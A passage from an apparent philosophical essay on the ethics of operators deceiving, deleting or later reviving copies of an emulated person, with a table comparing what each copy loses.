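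One could object that the copies lose very little. Sandberg told Live Science that emulations can have "partial deaths", as when one takes a risk, is destroyed, and restarts from a backup without its latest memories. The original Hugh carries on from the morning he was copied, so perhaps deleting a copy is like Hugh forgetting a day. Hanson's short-lived workers think of themselves this way. But Sandberg's emulation chose to take the risk, a choice that a deceived copy could not make. If Hugh does see his copies as forgotten days, that is a reason to tell them, since the news would hardly trouble them.

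Suppose the operators save a deceived copy, revive him in ten years and explain everything. He gets back the future he would have lost, and he no longer believes something false about himself, but he doesn't get back the choice he would have had that day. Bradley and Saad quote the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel on a man who steals $1,000 from a colleague and has still wronged her even if he returns the money.

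| What the operators do | Does the copy lose his future? | Could he choose how to spend the day? | Does he ever learn the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceive him, then delete him | Yes | No | No |
| Deceive him, then revive him and explain | No | No | Yes |
| Tell him, then delete him | Yes | Only if he may refuse to work | Yes |
| Tell him, then let him live on | No | Only if he may refuse to work | Yes |

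The lost choice matters less if the copy goes on living. A man with 40 more years to live has lost one afternoon to the deception, and he may well not mind, especially if the trial found a drug that works. He could also be furious about the ten years he missed, or about waking to find the original living with his wife. Either way, he could finally say what he thought of the arrangement, and the operators would owe him an apology and some help in starting again.
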